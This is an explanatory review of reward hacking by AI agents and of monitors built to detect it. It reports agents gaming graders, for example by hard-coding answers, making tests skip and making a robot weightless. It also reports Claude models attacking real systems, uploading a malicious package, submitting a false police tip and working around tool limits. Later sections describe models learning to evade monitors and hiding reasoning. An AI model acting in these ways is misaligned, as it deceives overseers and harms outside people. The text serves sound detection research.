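The best automated readers caught 80 to 90% of the labeled runs in this collection at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Seeing the model's private reasoning made little difference to how well automated readers detected reward hacking. METR suspects this is because an exploit has to appear in the agent's code or commands, whereas a model that fails on purpose can keep its intention out of its visible work.

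### Are transcripts enough?

Zheng and colleagues got a much less favorable result. They selected 456 trajectories from more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks, and three people independently reviewed each one before settling their disagreements. They found reward hacking in 314, or 69%. As with METR's labels, this share is not a base rate. Terminal-Bench 3 supplied 252 of the 314 cases, although the other two benchmarks account for nearly all of the 31,000 runs, and the collection includes exploits that researchers deliberately elicited.

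The detection system BenchShield follows each run through a fixed series of stages, from environment setup through the agent's work, submission and grading to the recording of the score. The evaluation software keeps a log of what passes from one stage to the next, such as which protected files the agent could see, what the grader received and where the final score came from. A program checks this log against a set of rules without using a language model, which takes less than two minutes per run.

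Rules cannot settle every question. The log may record that an agent downloaded a file, but deciding whether the file was background reading or an answer key requires judgment. BenchShield passes such questions to six language-model auditors, each of which sees only the evidence for its own question. The auditors can add labels but cannot change the logged facts. If evidence is missing or contradictory, the system gives no verdict.

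The test used 60 tasks chosen because it was impossible to tell from their files alone what the agent had done. For each task, Zheng and colleagues tried to set up a run of the official solution, an honest run with an exploit available, and a replay of a known exploit. They could set up 144 of the 180 combinations of task and run type.

| Kind of run | Runs | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
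|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official solution | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest run, exploit available | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replayed exploit | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 144 | 121 | 5 | 18 |

BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 runs and was right in 121 of them, an accuracy of 96%. Counting the runs without a verdict as failures would lower the accuracy to 84%.

For comparison, Zheng and colleagues gave a language model only the task description, the agent's transcript and the reported outcome, and asked whether the agent had reward hacked. The model was right 36% of the time on average. When they took the majority answer from three trials, it missed 65% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the runs without exploits. They describe the sample as 40 trajectories, but these rates fit 40 runs with exploits and 40 without, with 26 missed exploits and 25 false alarms.

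Zheng and colleagues conclude that a transcript does not carry enough signal for reliable detection. That may be true, but a lack of signal does not easily explain the model's 36% accuracy, because guessing would be right about half the time. If the 80 runs were independent, guessing would do this badly only about once in a hundred experiments. The runs came from just 26 tasks, so chance is a somewhat better explanation than that figure suggests. It is more likely that the model applied a different definition of reward hacking from the annotators'.

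If an agent tries an exploit, abandons it and then solves the task honestly, some benchmarks count the run as reward hacking and others don't. A reader who looks for suspicious behaviour will flag many of these runs. The same reader may miss a run in which the agent submits a file that disables part of the grader, because nothing in the text looks like cheating to someone who doesn't know how the grader works.

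This helps to explain why transcript readers did so well on METR's collection. Every natural example there had attracted attention through its score, its wording or an automated reading of its transcript. METR's label also describes an attempt to get around the limits of a task, which is behaviour that a transcript records. Zheng and colleagues' annotators could also use the grader's code and the reward records, so their labels may depend on facts the transcript reader never saw. The comparison runs probably differed too. METR used runs that reviewers had confirmed as harmless, while the honest runs in a collection built to study exploits may look more suspicious than average.

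The gap between 36% and 96% can't be attributed to infrastructure records alone, because the transcript reader and BenchShield were tested on different runs. The transcript reader also had to answer yes or no every time, while BenchShield could decline. BenchShield had six specialized auditors and information about which files the task protected. A fairer test would give the same auditors the same runs, once with the infrastructure records and once without.

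BenchShield depends on part of the transcript. Its recorder cannot capture the agent's file edits and commands directly, so it reconstructs them from the logged tool calls. In two of the cases that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, the infrastructure log showed nothing wrong, and the verdict came from the content of the agent's work.

One of these agents had to write a program that recognizes equivalent answers to mathematics problems. Its program contained memorized answers to the practice problems. For other problems, it searched the grading process's memory for the expected verdict. The second agent had to make a two-legged robot walk, jump and run in a simulation. Its program rewrote the file describing the robot so that the robot weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any movement pass. The agent had only written the file it was supposed to submit, and the tampering happened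 later, when the grader ran that file. But the transcript contained the code, including a comment stating its purpose, and several revisions. In one revision, the agent fixed the tampering code so that it would work during grading, which makes an innocent explanation hard to believe.

A transcript can be enough to identify an exploit when the exploit is visible in the agent's code or commands and the reader knows what the task permits. A transcript alone does not show what the grader received or whether an attempt affected the score. The full BenchShield check costs about $5 to $10 per run, which seems reasonable for a few hundred runs of an evaluation whose results matter, but not for 25,000 attempts in each training step.

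### Unintended actions on real systems

Checking what happened is harder when agents can reach the internet, because some of the consequences occur on computers that the designer doesn't control. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that it had searched its own evaluations and found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were supposed to attack a fictional target and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They were still trying to complete the exercise, so it isn't clear that these were environment exploits, but finding them posed the same difficulties.

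The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which the model might have had internet access. An AI agent helped find these transcripts but missed others. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August, while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Sampling calculations can't account for this kind of error because they apply only to the transcripts in the pool.

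Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude read those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, though the first stage would have excluded any transcript with no visible sign of internet access.

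Reading the transcripts also led Anthropic to a conclusion it later withdrew. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public site from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first took this as evidence that the model had attacked real systems by mistake. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

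Two further tests changed its view. In the first, researchers restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In the second, they showed fresh copies of the model individual tool outputs from the run, without the preceding conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. Both tests suggest the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. A reviewer who reads only the reasoning can easily adopt the same interpretation, as one of Anthropic's automated monitors did.

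In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further, less serious cases. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

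In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms in general. A reviewer checking the transcript against a list of prohibited actions might therefore have let the tip pass, even though the designers plainly did not want the model to invent a statement.

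The transcript could show what Claude entered in the form but not what happened to the tip afterwards. The police checked the website's records, found that the tip had been marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They first learned of it when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

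## Automated classifiers for reward hacking

A monitor is an automated classifier that scores each run for reward hacking and flags any run whose score passes a threshold. Training at scale depends on monitors because nobody can read every run. A designer can measure how reliably a monitor catches misbehaviour, but the usual figures are easy to misread.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Researchers mostly report four numbers:

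- The *true-positive rate*, or recall, is the share of hacking runs that the monitor flags.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of honest runs that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that really involve hacking.
- *AUC* (area under the curve) is the measure Pan and colleagues used for their detectors, the chance that a random hacking run outscores a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1.

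A lower threshold catches more hacking but also flags more honest runs. Papers therefore often report the true-positive rate at the threshold that flags 5% of honest runs. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the fraction of pairs of one hacking run and one honest run in which the hacking run scores higher. Suppose three hacking runs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four honest runs score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The hacking run scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

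Precision is the only one of the four that depends on how common hacking is, and it is what a designer who receives an alarm most wants to know. Suppose 2% of 10,000 runs involve hacking, and a monitor catches 83% of the hacking at a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 166 of the 200 hacking runs and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. Its precision is 166 ÷ 656, or about 25%, so three out of four alarms are false. The same monitor looks very different at other base rates:

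| Share of runs with hacking | Hacking runs | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,660 | 400 | 81% |
| 2% | 200 | 166 | 490 | 25% |
| 0.2% | 20 | about 17 | 499 | 3% |

When hacking is rare, reducing false alarms raises precision more than catching the last few exploits does. In the middle row, a monitor that caught all 200 hacking runs would still have a precision of only 29%. One that caught 83% of them but flagged 1% of honest runs would reach 63%.

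Whether 25% precision is good enough depends on how the flagged runs are used. It is excellent for a reviewer, who would find 166 exploits by reading the 656 flagged transcripts but only about 13 by reading 656 random ones. But if the training software removes the reward from every flagged run, it penalizes 490 legitimate runs along with the 166 that contain exploits.

### Judges that read actions and reasoning

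The easiest monitor to build is a judge, a language model prompted to look for cheating. A designer can show it only the agent's actions (its commands, edits and final output) or the agent's private reasoning as well. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) compared these two approaches at OpenAI while a new reasoning model was training on coding tasks. The judge was GPT-4o, a weaker model. During training, the new model found two exploits that worked in nearly every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the test software skip tests.

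| What the judge read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both together | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The reasoning helped so much because the model often wrote down what it was about to do. In one case it wrote that a real solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" the check instead. The judge also detected the skipped tests before the researchers did.

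Baker and colleagues could calculate recall because a simple text search finds both exploits once somebody knows about them. The same search understates precision, because the judge was looking for any kind of cheating and a correct flag for some other exploit counts as an error. But both exploits were very common, and precision would have been lower for a rare one. Neither figure covers exploits that nobody noticed. The researchers knew of few exploits that the judge had missed, but they had not looked systematically.

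METR's judges did about equally well with and without the agents' reasoning, so its value evidently varies. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,632 exploits of 331 command-line tasks. Three models produced the exploits after being prompted to look for ways to pass without doing the work. A GPT-5.4 judge scored three versions of each exploit, and the researchers compared the scores with those of 2,352 honest runs.

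| What the judge read | AUC | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The full run | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and their outputs only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUC falls by only 0.05 from top to bottom, but the share of exploits caught nearly halves. If 2% of runs involved hacking, precision would drop from 25% to 15%.

The missing reasoning explains only part of the fall in the catch rate. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) points out that the full runs still contain the prompt that told the agent to hack, which the honest runs lack. A crude classifier that only counted words in the first two actions reached an AUC of about 0.97, as high as the judge's. The rewritten version removes the prompt, but also some of the reasoning that a judge could fairly have used. The missing reasoning therefore lowered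 the catch rate by between 18 points (62 to 44) and 38 points (82 to 44).

It also depends on how clearly the actions reveal the exploit. The judge detected Gemini 3.1 Pro's exploits less accurately from actions alone (AUC 0.88) than GPT-5.4's (0.95). METR's collection may have contained more exploits that were obvious from the code.

### A small encoder

Belenky and colleagues estimate that a GPT-5.4 judge costs roughly one cent for a run of 10,000 tokens. At that price, judging a single MiMo-V2.6 training step, with 25,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, would cost about $2,500.

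An alternative that takes less compute uses an encoder, a network of only 14 million parameters that converts a trajectory into 128 numbers. One can picture these as the coordinates of a point on a sphere. Each training example has three yes-or-no labels: whether the run earned the reward, whether it was a hack, and whether the prompt had told the agent to hack. Training adjusts the encoder so that the distance between two points reflects how many of these labels differ. A simple classifier then learns which part of the sphere contains the hacks.

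On 690 runs of tasks that did not appear in training, the encoder detected 83% of the hacks at a 5% false-positive rate, with an AUC of 0.947. Given the same information, the *Terminal Wrench* judge detected 71%, with an almost identical AUC. The encoder ran on a laptop and cost very roughly a ten-thousandth as much per run as the judge.

However, this small network depends on the reasoning text even more than the judge does. It caught only 9% of the hacks when the researchers removed that text, and a version trained from scratch without it caught 23%, compared with the judge's 44%. The actions therefore contain some evidence of hacking, but the network could use little of it.

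The first fifth of the run accounted for more than half of the influence on the encoder's scores for hacks. In Zheng and colleagues' collection, the median exploit attempt began 60% of the way through. The two collections differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the encoder may partly be detecting agents that set out to cheat from the start. It might do worse on agents that begin with honest work.

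### Reading internal activity

A language model computes thousands of numbers, called *activations*, for every token it reads or writes. A monitor can read this internal state directly, usually with a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns which patterns of activations accompany a behaviour.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, built monitors of this kind from 173,561 attempts by the model Qwen3-8B at programming-contest problems. In some the model could edit the tests, and in others only its own solution. One version of the monitor works like this:

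1. For each token the model writes, take the activations from two of its layers.
2. Convert them into a single suspicion score for that token.
3. Average the eight highest scores so far.

Averaging only the highest scores keeps a long stretch of ordinary code from masking a few suspicious tokens. The monitor uses activations the model has already computed, so it adds only about 3 milliseconds, and it can raise an alarm before the model finishes writing.

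The best version combines several such scores with 22 simple features of the finished files. It had an AUC of 0.997 and caught 99% of the shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 2% of runs involved hacking, its precision would be about 67%. But the file features alone, which require no access to the model's internals, reached an AUC of 0.985, so the internal activity added little on these short tasks. Its clearer advantage is speed, because it can be checked while the model is still writing the files.

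A probe like this learns from examples of the behaviour, which a designer may not have until a model starts to misbehave. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor in advance. They started with GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never hacked their coding environment. A different language model wrote made-up attempts at the tasks, in which the solver used an exploit, considered one and rejected it, or was honest throughout. The researchers fed these texts through GPT-OSS-20B and trained the monitor on the resulting activations. They then froze the monitor and applied it to a later version of the model, which had learned to hack over 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

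Among 553 answers from the later version, the monitor flagged every hacked answer and 14 that the labels counted as honest. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit. In one, the model had settled on an exploit but stopped before submitting any code, and the labels covered only submitted code. The AUC for individual tokens was 0.995, excluding passages in which the model only considered an exploit, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

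The designer still has to foresee the exploit. The made-up attempts covered the same three kinds the environment allowed, so the result is little evidence of how the monitor would handle a kind nobody had thought of.

### Why a high score can mislead

A monitor's score depends on the definition of hacking used to label the runs. Jiang and colleagues gave each run two labels. The attempt label records whether the final files contain a shortcut, such as a changed test or a hard-coded answer. The success label also requires that the shortcut worked, meaning the code passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. Among the test runs with editable tests, 2,478 contained a shortcut, but the shortcut worked in only 333.

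Monitors trained on success labels recognized successful exploits fairly well, with AUCs from 0.74 to 0.99. On all shortcuts, including failed ones, the same monitors' AUCs fell to between 0.13 and 0.65. Most were far worse than guessing, because the training labels had counted every failed shortcut as honest. Monitors trained on attempt labels scored about 0.95 or better on the same test. Attempts are probably the better target for training, since a model that tries to cheat and fails may succeed later. Estimating how much exploits have inflated a benchmark score requires identifying the successful ones.

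Labels can also be incomplete. At first, Jiang and colleagues had a judge examine only runs that passed the visible tests or changed them. A later check of the remaining runs found another 8,413 shortcuts, about a quarter of the final total. Under the earlier labels, a monitor that correctly flagged those runs would have appeared to raise thousands of false alarms.

Using the same problems for training and testing can inflate a monitor's score too. Suppose agents exploit problem A in 90% of runs and problem B in 10%, with equally many runs of each. A monitor that has learned only to tell the two problems apart can flag every run on A and none on B, which catches 90% of the hacking at a 10% false-positive rate.

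Belenky and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both avoided this by testing on problems outside the training set. Even then, a monitor may learn what exploitable problems tend to look like. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated AUC separately for each problem and averaged the results. One text classifier, trained and tested on success labels, had an AUC of 0.93 across all problems together but only 0.74 within problems. Three problems supplied 80% of the successful exploits in that test, and much of the higher figure therefore came from telling problems apart.

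Prompted examples of reward hacking may be easier to detect than natural ones. Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs with a neutral prompt, so Jiang and colleagues had to encourage shortcuts. Agents encouraged this way may state their intentions more openly, and their output can contain traces of the prompt. Bercovich and colleagues rewrote their hacking runs to remove such traces, but Belenky and colleagues found that 34% of the rewritten runs still seemed to mention the assignment, in phrases like "authorized Red Team QA Agent". Belenky and colleagues removed these runs because a monitor could have scored well just by recognizing phrases that no natural run would contain.

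Jiang and colleagues found that their monitors worked about as well on runs whose prompts did not permit shortcuts. But on a different set of coding tasks, the AUC of their preferred activation monitor dropped to 0.63, while an alternative design that had looked slightly worse reached 0.92. Designers therefore have to retest monitors in each new environment, where the monitors may rank differently.

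Labels are more reliable when designers plant the exploits themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds on 89 command-line tasks and plants two kinds of exploit, a hidden solution and tests the agent can read. Its software detects when an agent uses one, so no judge has to interpret the run. It detects only the planted exploits, so an agent that used a different one would be labelled honest.

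### Adding the monitor to the reward

A designer with a good monitor will be tempted to use it in training by reducing the reward for every run it flags. Researchers disagree about whether this is wise.

Repairing an environment's flaws one at a time is slow, and designers can't repair flaws they haven't found. Penalizing reward hacking might discourage agents from exploiting unknown flaws too. Xiaomi's grading agent, for example, kept confirmed hacking rare by withholding the reward from copied fixes.

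The objection to training a model against a monitor is that the monitor becomes part of the environment, and the model can exploit its mistakes like any other flaw. Ofria ran into the same problem when he let a test decide which organisms survived. If a model learns to satisfy the monitor while still cheating, the designer has a dishonest model and can no longer tell.

Baker and colleagues saw this happen in a second experiment, with a less advanced model and a judge that read only the reasoning. Early in training, the penalized model produced more honest solutions than one trained without the penalty, and hacked no more often. Later it still hacked at a considerable rate, though less than the unpenalized model. By then the judge's recall, which was nearly perfect without the penalty, had fallen almost to zero. The researchers detected the continued hacking only through a separate check,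 which undid the model's changes to the tests and ran them again.

They suggest that developers may have to leave the reasoning free of such pressure and accept a somewhat less capable or more expensive model, a trade-off they call a "monitorability tax". Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that readable reasoning may be fragile, and they urge developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

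Several experiments from 2026 had better results. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward

R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 if it doesn't, ψ is the monitor's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a shortcut passes the tests and the monitor gives it 0.9. An honest failure earns about 0, so the penalty has to push the shortcut's reward below that. The last column of the table gives the measured share of passing solutions that cheated. The training problems differed slightly between rows.

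| λ | Reward for the shortcut (example) | Passing solutions that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 1 | 82–91% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 30% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 2–3% |
| 10 | −8 | 1–5% |

With the two largest penalties, honest passing solutions also rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%, and the monitor remained accurate as the model changed. However, the model learned to evade a different monitor, which classified runs by the words in their files. That monitor's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. An activation monitor that was not used in the reward still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

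Ustaomeroglu and Qu used their monitor in two ways. When they used it as a penalty on the reward, hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in three repeated runs, and the model solved more problems honestly than one trained without the monitor. The monitor still flagged nearly all of a set of known hacks afterwards. When they instead put the monitor's score into the loss, the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights, the monitor no longer flagged the known hacks after training. This may be because the second method lets training adjust the weights specifically to lower the monitor's score.

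Reward penalties do not always prevent hacking either. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ten times in each setting. On coding tasks, most runs with an ordinary penalty from a probe or a judge still ended in hacking because the model learned to evade the monitor. The monitors' accuracy before training did not predict how well they would work during training.

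Wong and colleagues compared these with artificial monitors, which they made by taking the true labels and reversing a random share of them. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as real ones that had been at least as accurate before training, or better. Some arithmetic shows why a random 10% of errors does little harm. Code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests adds 3, and a flag costs 3:

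- A hack always passes, and the monitor flags it nine times in ten: 0.5 + 3 − 2.7 = 0.8.
- An honest attempt passes about 35% of the time, and the monitor flags it one time in ten: 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25.

Honest work therefore earns a higher reward on average. But a real monitor's errors follow a pattern, so it may miss one kind of hack every time, and that kind would receive the full reward of 3.5.

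Wong and colleagues got better results when they lowered the threshold, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and either used a more capable judge or, with probes, dropped flagged runs from training instead of penalizing them. In a medical chat task, where the model could gain reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, these changes reduced hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the flaw. In a biography task, where the model could gain reward by inventing facts, the judge reduced hacking by 86 points but the probe by only 9.

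Even without a monitor, hacking was less common on easier problems. All unmonitored runs on the hard coding problems ended in hacking, but only 60% of runs on the easy ones did. This fits the earlier example of eight attempts at a hard bug, in which copying the fix was the only behaviour that training could reinforce.

Wong and colleagues emphasize that no method completely removed hacking without reducing performance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports better results with the same model on similar coding and medical tasks. Its best methods performed about as well as training without the flaw, with no significant increase in hacking, though results varied between runs.

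The monitors that held up best had mostly been trained on examples of the exploits in question. Jiang and colleagues took their examples from the same model in the same kind of environment, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu had examples written for the purpose. The ordinary probes in Wong and colleagues' experiments were trained on other data. When the researchers trained a probe on hacks from their own coding environment, it suppressed hacking too, although the model still learned some evasion in new runs. These few studies of fairly small models suggest that penalties work best on exploits the designer already knows about. Designers can often remove such exploits by repairing the environment, which weakens the main argument for penalties.

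Anyone who trains against a monitor should keep a separate check that is not part of the reward and works differently from the monitor. When Wong and colleagues trained against a judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that were not used in training also fell, by 30 to 34%, so a second judge would have given only a weak warning.

Using a monitor only to find flaws and then repairing them puts much less pressure on the model. Baker and colleagues note that even this might slowly favor exploits that the monitor misses, because nobody repairs those, but they had found no evidence of it.

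### Reasoning that models do not write down

Leaving the reasoning alone preserves it as evidence only as long as models write down what matters. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops, and that the limits of many newer ones are poorly understood.

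Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that read activations, including some that translate them into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. An accurate reconstruction means the description contained a lot of information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

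A reviewer or a judge could read such descriptions much like a transcript. However, training rewards only accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the auditors checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this kind of tool in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.
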